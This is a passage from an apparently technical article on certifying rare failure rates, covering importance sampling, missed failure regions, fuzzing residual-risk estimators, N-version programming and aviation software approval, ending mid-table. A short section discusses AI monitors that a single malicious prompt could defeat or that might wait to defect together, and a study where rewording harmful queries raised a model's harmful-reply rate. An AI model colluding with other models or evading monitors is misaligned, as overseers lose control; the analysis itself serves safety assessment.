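Because q(x) is never smaller than (1 − α)P(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the tests come from each source, the largest possible weight is 2. In the example with three kinds of trip, this would cut the weight of an ordinary trip from 9.89 to about 1.8.

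*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this cap to turn a reweighted estimate into a certificate. A viable initial set is a collection of starting conditions from which a system should behave correctly, such as the speeds and distances at which a car can still brake in time. Engineers often calculate such a set from a simplified model. Dietrich and colleagues check it in a more realistic simulator. They train a statistical model to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and use it to choose tests, most of them near that boundary. They then draw a shape around the predicted failures and sample evenly inside it.

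Let Z be the average weighted result over N tests, V the variance of those results, and β the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

(The printed theorem puts the last term under the square root, but the last line of its proof gives this form.) The square-root term shrinks as 1/√N and the last term as 1/N. A well-aimed proposal makes V very small, so the bound can approach the true value at a rate close to 1/N.

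Dietrich and colleagues tested this on adaptive cruise control, where a car has to brake behind the car in front. They calculated the set of safe starting conditions for braking of 8 metres per second squared, then simulated braking of only 3. In a separate run of 100 million samples, 0.845% of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision. With ten times as many tests, the reweighted bound was about ten times closer to this value, while the bound from simple failure counting was only about three times closer.

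The gain was smaller for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. The search had missed some of the failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the tests from its proposal distribution. With a million tests, the reweighted bound was 1.38% and the counting bound was 1.43%, while the true value was about 1.37%. Both experiments are good evidence that reweighting gives tighter estimates, but the failures were common enough for plain testing to find several in the first 1,000 runs.

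### What the search could have missed

Suppose the vehicle's maker runs 10,000 tests, half from a search and half from the operating distribution. The search has missed a region of failures that has probability r in real use. Only the 5,000 ordinary tests can be relied on to reach that region, and the chance that they all miss it is

(1 − r)^5,000.

This is still 5% when r is about 6 in 10,000. If the maker had drawn all 10,000 tests from the operating distribution, the zero-failure bound would have been 3 in 10,000. Using some of the tests for the search therefore doubled the bound on the probability of failures the search missed. If 90% of the tests came from the search, the bound would be 30 in 10,000.

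The published bound is looser still. When no test fails, Z and V are both zero, and at 95% confidence with α = 0.5 the last term is

7 × 3.69 × 2 / (3 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0017.

That is nearly six times the plain zero-failure bound. Finding failures doesn't remove this term. If the search in the example with three kinds of trip had settled on rain and glare, 10,000 tests would estimate the failure probability of 0.0002 to within about 10%, but the published bound would be about 0.002. Plain testing would typically find two failures in 10,000 trips and give a bound of about 0.0006. By this calculation, the published bound becomes tighter than the one from plain testing only at about a million tests.

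A sharper inequality could bring the bound down towards 6 in 10,000, but going much lower requires an assumption about where failures can occur. Suppose the tester knows that no possible failure has a weight above w. A missed region with probability r then makes up at least r/w of the tests, so N tests without a failure there give a limit of about

3w/N.

To certify a failure probability of one in a million with 10,000 tests, w can be at most 1/300. The proposal's probabilities add up to 1, so trips with weights that small can make up at most one in 300 trips in real use. So the tester would have to know, from something other than the tests, that the vehicle can't fail on the other 299.

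Such knowledge is sometimes available. Engineers may be able to prove that a simple controller is safe within certain limits, or show that a collision is physically impossible when no other vehicle is near. Without such knowledge, reweighting can make the estimate for the failures that the search found more precise, but it can't certify a failure probability below about one divided by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues in effect accept this limit. When a model made no errors on a template in a million runs, they reported the ordinary binomial upper bound of 5.3 errors per million at 99% confidence.

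### Crash rates for driverless vehicles

The largest reported savings come from driving simulations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to endanger the vehicle under test. The surrounding vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at critical moments a trained neural network sets the probability that one of them cuts in or brakes.

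Training such a network is hard because most driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from it. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments, which in one experiment made up 99.3% of the data. They also rewarded the network for making the reweighted estimate more precise, rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre tests in this hostile traffic. After reweighting, the result agreed with the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, 1.6 crashes per 10 million tests. Feng and colleagues checked this by running 234 million ordinary tests, enough for about 37 crashes. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average in hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

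They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million. Those figures imply a crash rate of roughly one per million tests. An estimate that low is possible from 156 tests only if nearly all crashes begin at the moments the method marks as critical, because so few tests would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million crash that began at any other time.

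That assumption may not hold for a vehicle whose mistakes differ from human ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of driverless-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Liu, Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the *Nature* paper, propose that independent assessors use importance sampling to estimate a vehicle's crash rate before its large-scale release. Their method identifies critical moments by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash.

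Liu and colleagues add a separate test of basic skills, such as responding to a pedestrian or to a vehicle that cuts in. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed on 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The software clearly performed poorly, but this was a weak trial of the method because 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have included about 30 crashes.

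### How the answer depends on the operating distribution

Every weight contains P(x), so an error in the assumed operating distribution carries over into the estimate. In the example with three kinds of trip, suppose strong glare occurs on 1% of trips instead of the assumed 0.1%. The true failure probability is then 0.0011, but the tests and their outcomes don't change, so the tester still calculates 0.0002.

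Such an error is easy to correct. Once the tester learns the true frequency of glare, they can reweight the existing test results to get a new estimate. The tester can also try several plausible frequencies and report how much the estimate changes.

The frequencies of rare situations are hard to measure. If a combination of glare and road markings never appears in a million recorded trips, an engineer can conclude only that it occurs on at most about 3 trips per million. The engineer could instead multiply the frequency of the glare by the frequency of the markings, but the result would be wrong if the two tend to occur together. For the self-driving truck described earlier, an engineer who assumed that sensor errors were independent would give the collisions almost no weight, even if a misaligned sensor made them common.

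Liu and colleagues had to construct much of their operating distribution because traffic recordings contain so few crashes. They take ordinary driving from recorded data, then give each simulated driver a small probability of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. They base the causes on crash research, which attributes about 41% of errors to recognition, 33% to decisions, 11% to execution and 7% to sleep. Then they adjust the error rates until the simulated mix of crash types matches the real one. This is a sensible approach, but many combinations of errors could presumably produce the same crash statistics, and a driverless vehicle might cope well with some and badly with others.

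Language models have a similar problem, because the probability of a harmful reply depends on how people phrase their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful query 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate of harmful replies in use, which depends on how often people choose each wording.

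Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by using a second language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text. When they changed that second model, the estimated chance that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B would write an extremely long reply fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. The prompts are also unlike normal use, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

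*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) also estimates the probability of rare failures through a chain of larger ratios, and openly makes the same assumption. It takes the operating distribution as given, so every failure lies inside the modelled domain "by definition". The assurance company DNV, which took part in the cruise-control study, makes a similar point in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It says the resulting guarantee is conditional on a realistic simulator and an appropriate operating distribution, and argues that such evidence is still valuable when assessors can examine and challenge the conditions.

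How much a certificate leaves out then depends on what the operating distribution includes. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers, but they mainly modelled two, road layout and moving objects. They left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. Moss and colleagues estimated how often a neural network would fail to detect a runway, as part of work to support certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their operating distribution had two variables, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The resulting estimate covers how often the network will fail across different angles and distances, but it doesn't account for how often fog or snow will hide the runway.

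## How adaptive search can give false assurance

A reweighted estimate can be badly wrong even when the operating distribution is accurate. If the search missed a group of failures, the estimate leaves them out, and its error bars may not reflect the omission.

### Missing one of two failure regions

Suppose the driverless vehicle's safety depends on one number, X, the error of a sensor measured in standard deviations. X follows a bell curve centred on zero. When X is above 4, the vehicle drifts onto the verge, and when X is below −3.6, it drifts into oncoming traffic. The failure probability is

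P(X > 4) + P(X < −3.6) = 0.32 in 10,000 + 1.59 in 10,000 ≈ 1.9 in 10,000.

A search that starts with positive errors finds the failures above 4. The tester then uses the same bell curve, shifted to centre on 4, as the proposal distribution. About half the tests fail, which looks efficient. Each failure at x gets a weight of P(x)/q(x) = e^(8−4x), or about 1/3,000 at x = 4. After 10,000 tests, the estimate will be close to 0.32 in 10,000, a sixth of the true value. The reported standard error will be about 2% of the estimate, so the true value is more than 230 reported standard errors away.

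The region below −3.6 is at least 7.6 standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, so a single test has only about a 1.5 × 10^−14 chance of landing there.

| Tests centred on 4 | Typical estimate | Reported standard error | Chance that any test lands below −3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 in 10,000 | 2% of the estimate | 1 in 7 billion |
| 1 million | 0.32 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 70 million |
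| 100 million | 0.32 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 1 in 700,000 |

More tests make the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because campaigns that almost never happen would give enormous estimates. If one of 10,000 tests did land below −3.6, its weight would be around 10 billion and the estimated failure probability would jump to about a million, although no probability can exceed 1. The real standard error, which includes the effect of these rare campaigns, is about 24, some 36 million times the reported one.

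Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. They consider failures above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and tests centred on γ. Unless the number of tests grows faster than any power of γ, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper region alone. The true relative error grows exponentially with γ, but the relative error calculated from the tests very probably grows far more slowly, so the estimate looks sound. The sensor example has γ = 4 and k = 0.9. With the same k, the underestimate gets worse as failures get rarer. The estimate is too low by a factor of 13 at γ = 5 and 35 at γ = 6.

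If the search misses the rarer of the two failure regions, its estimate of the failure probability may be nearly right while its estimate of the expected loss is far too low. Suppose the vehicle drifts into oncoming traffic only when X is below −5. That region makes up less than 1% of the failure probability. But if a head-on collision does 10,000 times as much harm as a drift onto the verge, the missed region accounts for about 99% of the expected loss.

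Plain random testing would have done better in the original example, because 10,000 random tests would have had an 80% chance of including at least one failure below −3.6. A proposal with half its tests centred on each region would do better still, with a standard error of about 2.5% after 10,000 tests, but a tester can build it only after finding both regions.

### Why the usual checks can pass

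Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out roughly how many tests a reweighted estimate needs. Each failure has a ratio, which is its probability among real failures divided by its probability under the proposal. The average logarithm of this ratio, over failures as they occur in real use, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, L. If the logarithms stay close to L, the tester needs about e^L tests.

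If the vehicle could fail only above 4, L would be about 1.5. The threshold would be around 4 tests, and a few hundred would give a usable estimate. With both regions, L is about 26.6 and the formula gives roughly 350 billion tests. Even that is too few, because the logarithms are far from their average, near 32 for failures in the lower region and slightly below zero for those in the upper one. A campaign of 350 billion tests would have only about a 0.5% chance of reaching the lower region.

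In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for avoiding this problem. As the estimation task gets harder, the estimate converges on the right answer if and only if the ratio for a randomly chosen real failure becomes negligible compared with the number of tests. Five in six real failures are in the lower region, where the ratio is typically about 75 trillion, so the tester would need far more than 75 trillion tests. No tester could calculate this without already knowing where the failures are. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge the same limitation in their formula.

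In practice, testers often estimate the variance from the test results and stop when it is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any chosen tolerance there is a number of tests by which this check will probably have passed, however hard the problem is. Their proof gives a number of about 2 × 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is more an objection in principle than a practical warning. But they also give an example with realistic numbers, in which they draw sets of 100 fair coin tosses and reweight them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity they estimate is known to equal 1, and the actual error is much larger than the reported standard error, which stays fairly small. A small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate result, because the tests that would reveal a large variance may be missing from the sample.

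They propose checking instead what share of the total weight is in the single largest weight, counting both passed and failed tests. The tester averages this share over repeated campaigns and accepts the sample size if the average is below, say, 1%. In the sensor example, the share is around 30% after 10,000 tests, so the tester would get a warning. But the weights don't depend on which tests fail, so the tester would get the same warning if the vehicle were perfectly safe below −3.6, even though the estimate would then already be accurate to about 2%. By about 10 billion tests, the share has dropped below 1% and the check passes, although there is only about a 1-in-7,000 chance that any test has reached the lower region.

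Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a simpler case where their check fails. Suppose the proposal picks one of a million situations with equal probability, but in real use one of them occurs half the time. Until a test picks that situation, every weight is exactly 1/2 and the largest share looks tiny. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 tests will never pick it.

### Bounding the region the search might have missed

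Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep-PrAE, gives an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. It relies on *orthogonal monotonicity*, the assumption that if one combination of disturbances causes a failure, so does any combination at least as extreme in every disturbance. Disturbances are measured from zero upwards, so larger values are more extreme.

If that is true, each safe test reveals more than its own result, because every milder combination must be safe too. For example, if the vehicle copes with a 2-metre sensor error in a wind of 15 metres per second, it must also cope with 1 metre and 10 metres per second. The method has four steps:

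1. Run a search of any kind and record which tests failed.
2. Mark as safe everything milder than some safe test. Treat everything else as a possible failure. This *outer approximation* is larger than the true failure region and, under the assumption, contains all of it.
3. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe tests, then make it more cautious until everything it calls safe is inside the region marked safe in step 2. This gives the outer approximation a smoother boundary.
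4. Find the likeliest point in the outer approximation, set aside the part of the region that lies beyond it, find the likeliest point in what remains, and continue until nothing is left. These are the *dominating points*. Draw samples from a mixture of bell curves centred on all of them, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole outer approximation.

The smoothing in step 3 matters because a jagged boundary has many dominating points, and the estimate gets less precise as their number grows. Step 4 needs no more simulated drives, because the network classifies which samples fall inside the outer approximation. The result should be at or above the true failure probability, apart from a small sampling error.

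Deep-PrAE worked well on a two-variable problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10^−24. A cross-entropy search that used a single bell curve found only one of the points and underestimated the probability by about half, while usually reporting a relative error below 5%. A method related to subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE took its first-stage tests from the same cross-entropy search, but its upper and lower bounds still contained the true value.

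Arief and colleagues then simulated a car following a human driver for 60 seconds, counting a collision between the two cars as a failure. The leading driver's acceleration changed randomly 15 times, once every 4 seconds. None of 10,000 plain random runs produced a collision. For one setting of the following car's brakes and throttle, Deep-PrAE found 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 without the neural network, and its relative error was about a third as large. Arief and colleagues calculate that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million, with a relative error of around 1%. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

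That 1% describes the random error in the bound and doesn't account for crashes that may lie outside the region the network learned. Since plain simulation produced no crashes, the experiment had no independent value to compare the bound with. Arief and colleagues conclude that two of the competing methods' estimates were too low, but they infer this from other methods' higher estimates.

A thousand random runs without a crash would support an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the crash probability. Deep-PrAE can address probabilities near one in 100 million with the same number of runs because it assumes that if a test is safe, all milder conditions are safe too.

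### When a more extreme disturbance is safer

Arief and colleagues describe the car-following problem only as "close to" orthogonally monotone. If the leading car brakes hard at first, both cars may be moving slowly by the time it brakes again, so a more extreme braking sequence could end more safely. They offer no guarantee for systems that break the monotonicity assumption, but suggest that researchers might learn a new way of describing the disturbances that would make it hold.

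Suppose X now measures glare on the same bell-curve scale. The vehicle fails when X is above 4, but also when X is between 0.500 and 0.501, because the camera switches exposure settings there and briefly loses the lane. Although the second range is narrow, X falls within it on about 3.5 trips in 10,000 in real use. The true failure probability is therefore about 3.8 in 10,000.

A search centred on 4 runs 10,000 tests and finds safe results right up to 4. The monotonicity assumption then implies that everything below 4 is safe, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability of about 0.32 in 10,000. The true probability is 12 times higher. The search has less than a 1% chance of testing the narrow range below 4 where a failure would contradict the assumption, whereas 10,000 ordinary trips would have a 97% chance of including at least one in that range.

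Li and colleagues found that real autopilots can fail easier cases after passing harder ones. A tester can look for such reversals, and a single one disproves the assumption that software that passes a harder case will also pass easier ones, but finding none doesn't prove it.

The method also becomes more conservative as the number of disturbances grows. For two independent random tests with 15 disturbances each, the chance that the first is milder than the second in all 15 is 1 in 2^15, or about 1 in 33,000. Each safe test therefore rules out very little, and the bound has to include a lot of territory that is probably safe. (A longer paper, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, extends the theory from bell curves to most distributions with light tails. Heavy-tailed disturbances need other methods.)

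### What an empty search supports

A search often finds no failures. This shows only that the search found none with the budget and disturbance model it used. The result doesn't give a failure probability, because the search didn't sample from the operating distribution and there are no failures to reweight.

The more likely a search was to find a failure that did exist, the more reassuring it is when the search finds nothing. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a vehicle has a certain kind of fault. If the search would find such a fault nine times out of ten, an empty result lowers the chance to about 2%. If another search with the same number of runs would find the fault only one time in ten, an empty result lowers the chance only to about 18%.

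The question of false assurance has a long history in *fuzzing*, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a fuzzing tool that runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities, and concludes that fuzzing provides little or no empirical evidence about which vulnerabilities remain.

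Fuzzing researchers have tried to estimate the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input will reveal a new bug. They usually can't measure this directly, so they estimate an upper limit, the chance that the next input will make the program do something new, such as run code that no earlier input has reached. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treated this as a problem of discovering species, for which the Good–Turing estimate is the standard tool, and argued that testers could calculate the risk efficiently and accurately during a fuzzing campaign.

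### Estimating what remains during an adaptive search

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. This assumption fits a *blackbox* fuzzer reasonably well, because it makes random changes to a fixed set of starting inputs. The more popular *greybox* fuzzers are adaptive. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the starting set and makes further changes to it. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains that each addition changes the distribution of later inputs, and the chance of finding a particular bug rises over time.

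Suppose a fuzzer runs a million inputs, and the last one is the only input to reach some new piece of code. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reaches new code is one in a million. But the fuzzer adds this input to its starting set and uses it for one in ten of the following tests. If one in 100 of those reaches further new code, the real chance is at least one in 1,000. The estimate is at least a thousand times too low because it is based almost entirely on tests run before the fuzzer found this input.

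Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) named this effect *adaptive bias* in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls that low.

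In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) measured the errors of three estimators meant for greybox fuzzing. They ran twenty 24-hour campaigns on each of eight widely used programs and compared each estimate with how often later inputs reached new code.

| Estimator | Average error | Smallest error on any program | Largest error on any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 100 times too low | 195,000 times too low |
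| Mean local | 70 times too high | 13 times too high | 740 times too high |
| Mean local, adjusted for dependence | 33 times too high | 2.3 times too high | 680 times too high |

The averages are taken on a logarithmic scale. The adjusted version counts the runs that reached new code, rather than the separate pieces of code, because a run that reaches one new piece often reaches hundreds of others.

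The Reset estimator's errors could lead an engineer to stop testing far too early, because its estimates were too low. Estimates that are too high waste testing time instead. The Reset estimator's largest error was on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, where about one input in 50 was still reaching new code. In blackbox campaigns on the same eight programs, the ordinary Good–Turing estimate generally erred by being too high.

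Even a perfect estimate of this kind would apply to the fuzzer's next input, not to the next input from a real user or attacker. A search that has stopped finding anything new may have found all the program's faults, or only the ones it can reach.

### Fixing failures and testing again

Developers usually fix the failures a search finds and then run the same search again. This makes the system safer, but the search results tend to improve faster than safety does, because each round removes only failures the search can reach.

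Suppose the vehicle fails on 10 trips in 10,000. Eight of those failures do 1 unit of harm each, and the other two do 1,000 units each. The search can reach only the faults behind the eight smaller failures. At first, 40% of its runs end in failure. After the developers fix every fault it finds, none do.

| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Search runs ending in failure | 40% | 0% |
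| Failure probability in real use | 10 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss per trip | 0.2008 | 0.2000 |

The fixes have reduced the failure probability by 80% but the expected loss by only 0.4%.

The self-driving truck study described earlier shows how this might happen. Adaptive stress testing found only one narrow pattern of collisions. If engineers fixed only that pattern and the same search then found no more collisions, the others that the diffusion method had found could remain. Similarly, one of Uesato and colleagues' body-control agents passed a rerun of its old failures but still fell in other cases.

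OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, has helped to find thousands of bugs. Yet GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that even mature projects enrolled for years can contain serious vulnerabilities. It draws on audits of popular projects that a member of GitHub's security laboratory carried out over the previous year. These audits don't show how common the remaining bugs are.

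Repeated testing causes a statistical problem too. Suppose a maker produces ten versions of the vehicle, each with a failure probability of exactly one in 1,000, and gives each a separate test of 3,000 random trips. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

A maker who tests ten versions and certifies the one that passed, without mentioning the other nine, has a 40% chance of issuing a certificate that overstates that version's safety.

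### Partial remedies

Combining different kinds of search is worthwhile because they can find very different failures, as adaptive stress testing and the diffusion method did with the moon lander. If three searches each had a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their misses were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But searches that follow the same signal, such as the distance to the nearest car, tend to miss the same faults. Running several searches also means splitting the testing budget or increasing it.

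Testers could estimate the number of failure modes in a system from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two samples. Suppose one search finds 20 modes and a second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second search found half of the first group, so if the searches are independent, its 15 modes are about half of the total, which is therefore about 30. The two searches have found 25 between them, leaving about 5. If there are another 30 modes that neither search can reach, the estimate stays the same. The 2023 paper on undiscovered vulnerabilities rejects this method for fuzzing because the samples aren't independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same fault.

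Developers can use the search as much as they like, then freeze the software and base the certificate only on a new set of random trips from the operating distribution. In the sensor example, 10,000 such trips would have had an 80% chance of revealing the missed region. In the example with ten versions, choosing one version and then testing it on 3,000 fresh trips brings the chance of a false certificate from 40% back to 5%.

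Developers can use each set of fresh trips only once. If the vehicle fails and they fix the fault, they need another set, and they still have to count the failed attempt. Adaptive search can't reduce the number of fresh trips that the zero-failure bound requires.

A defensive mixture is a compromise that draws only some of the tests from the operating distribution. If half of 10,000 tests came from that distribution, the chance of revealing the missed region would be 55%.

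Someone who isn't running the search can plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the search finds. Software engineers call this *error seeding*. If the search finds all 20 of 20 planted faults, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it finds at least 86% of faults like those. Testers need this detection rate to interpret a search that finds no failures, and error seeding can also quickly reveal that a search is useless.

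The result applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones. Engineers can plant a misaligned sensor or a late braking response, but not a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Planted faults that are easy to find will make a search look better than it is, and realistic ones take time to design. A tester who improves the search until it finds all 20 planted faults needs new ones to measure it again.

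**Sequential tests.** Some statistical tests remain valid even when earlier results decide what to test next and when to stop. To show that the failure probability is below some value p₀, the tester starts with a score of 1 and after each test multiplies it by

1 + λ(p₀ − Z).

Here Z is 0 if the vehicle passed and the reweighted result P(x)/q(x) if it failed. The tester can change the proposal and the stake λ between tests, but must fix both before running the next one, and λ must be small enough that the score can never become negative. If the true failure probability is p₀ or higher, the multiplier averages at most 1 on every test, whatever happened before. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A tester whose score reaches 20 can therefore stop and claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below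 p₀.

When every test comes from the operating distribution, the largest possible Z is 1. At the highest permitted stake, the score reaches 20 after about 3/p₀ tests without a failure, the same number as for the zero-failure bound, but a single failure reduces it to zero. At half that stake, a failure only halves the score, though reaching 20 takes about 6/p₀ tests even if none fail. The score also restarts at 1 after any fix to the software.

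Using a search increases the number of tests needed because the largest possible weight limits the stake. With a half-and-half defensive mixture, that weight is 2, and the tester needs about 6/p₀ tests without a failure at the highest permitted stake. If all the tests are centred on 4 in the sensor example, the weight e^(8−4x) grows without limit as x falls. The only permitted stake is then zero, so the score stays at 1 however many tests the tester runs.

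## Safety evidence when the tail cannot be measured

No practical number of trips can show that the driverless vehicle will almost never drive into a crowd, but a regulator still has to decide whether to allow it on the road. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem for decades, and they approve software without measuring how often it fails.

### Approving the design

Aviation regulators examine how developers specified, wrote and checked the software, rather than a measured failure rate. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes DO-178B, the guidelines then in use. They list 66 objectives, such as tracing requirements to the code and tests that implement them. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet all 66, and less critical classes must meet 65, 57 or 28.

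When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer by making possible a warning system that largely ended crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths.

But it isn't obvious why this approach works. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures is a rate, whereas the objectives are about correctness. Rushby connects the two through the chance that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software can't fail, so

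P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically require tests to show that its chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. Aircraft regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely on the chance of imperfection being low. Taken literally, this assumption would require a design process that leaves less than a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection.

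Rushby doubts this. Judging from known incidents, he puts the failure rate of recent software at perhaps one failure in 10 million hours, or worse. He suggests that extensive testing of the whole aircraft, for which developers claim no credit, may keep the second factor below 1 in 1,000. The design process would then only have to keep the chance of imperfection to 1 in 10,000. He also credits careful accident investigation, slow changes in design and a small number of experienced companies. He concludes that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". Another industry could therefore copy all 66 objectives and still lack whatever else has kept aircraft safe.

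Design evidence also depends on correct requirements. According to Rushby, essentially all flight software failures in the incident reports were traced to flawed requirements, and none to programming errors. The 737 MAX crashes fit this pattern because Boeing designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

### Making a single failure survivable

Aviation rules also forbid designs in which one failure can cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar principle for AI, because they see no way to prove that every system in a large population will always behave safely. In one of their examples, a catastrophe happens only if an AI agent and the two models that monitor it all misbehave on the same task. If each misbehaves on one task in 1,000, independently of the others, all three will misbehave on one task in a billion. A developer could measure each model's rate with a few thousand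 tests, but can reach the one-in-a-billion figure only by assuming independence.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

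Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, only 127 joint failures would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In one shared mistake, programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so contact between classmates doesn't explain them.

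In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents built on 23 models. The agents made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. The table compares the two experiments. Each group of three programs decides by majority vote, so it fails when at least two of them fail. The voting results for the student programs and both figures for independent failures in the last row were calculated from the published counts.

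| Results on one million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a group of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

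Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19 for the student programs and 3 for the AI-written ones. If the programs had failed independently, the factors would have been more than 600 and 1,000. Even when different agents wrote the programs, 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

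Both experiments used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not apply to others. They don't conclude that redundancy is useless, and a threefold improvement is worth having. But the results give little support for multiplying three small probabilities. As Butler and Finelli argued, nobody can test for independence once joint failures become very rare.

Clymer and colleagues recognise that AI monitors could fail together. The monitors may have learned from similar data, one malicious prompt may defeat all of them, or the models may wait for a chance to defect together. They suggest training monitors on different data and checking whether their mistakes become less correlated, which developers can do only for common mistakes.

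Rushby describes a different kind of backup, a monitor simple enough that it might be perfect. A perfect monitor catches every danger it was meant to catch, including those that are hard for the main system, so the argument doesn't require the two to fail independently. Suppose the vehicle's main software fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and an assessor gives its emergency-braking monitor a 1% chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a trip is then at most one in a million. The 1% is a judgement about the design, and it has to include the chance that the engineers overlooked a danger.

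Physically limiting harm doesn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A vehicle that can't exceed walking pace is unlikely to kill many people, whatever its software does. The limit also helps to justify the cap on loss that distribution-free methods require. However, it makes the vehicle less useful, so few people would want it.

### Releasing a system in stages

A maker can also limit how many people are at risk before a fault appears. Suppose it starts with 10 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, and increases the fleet tenfold every 90 days if there has been no serious crash.

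| Vehicles | Hours in this stage | Total hours so far | Limit on crash rate, at 95% confidence | Crashes in the next stage at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
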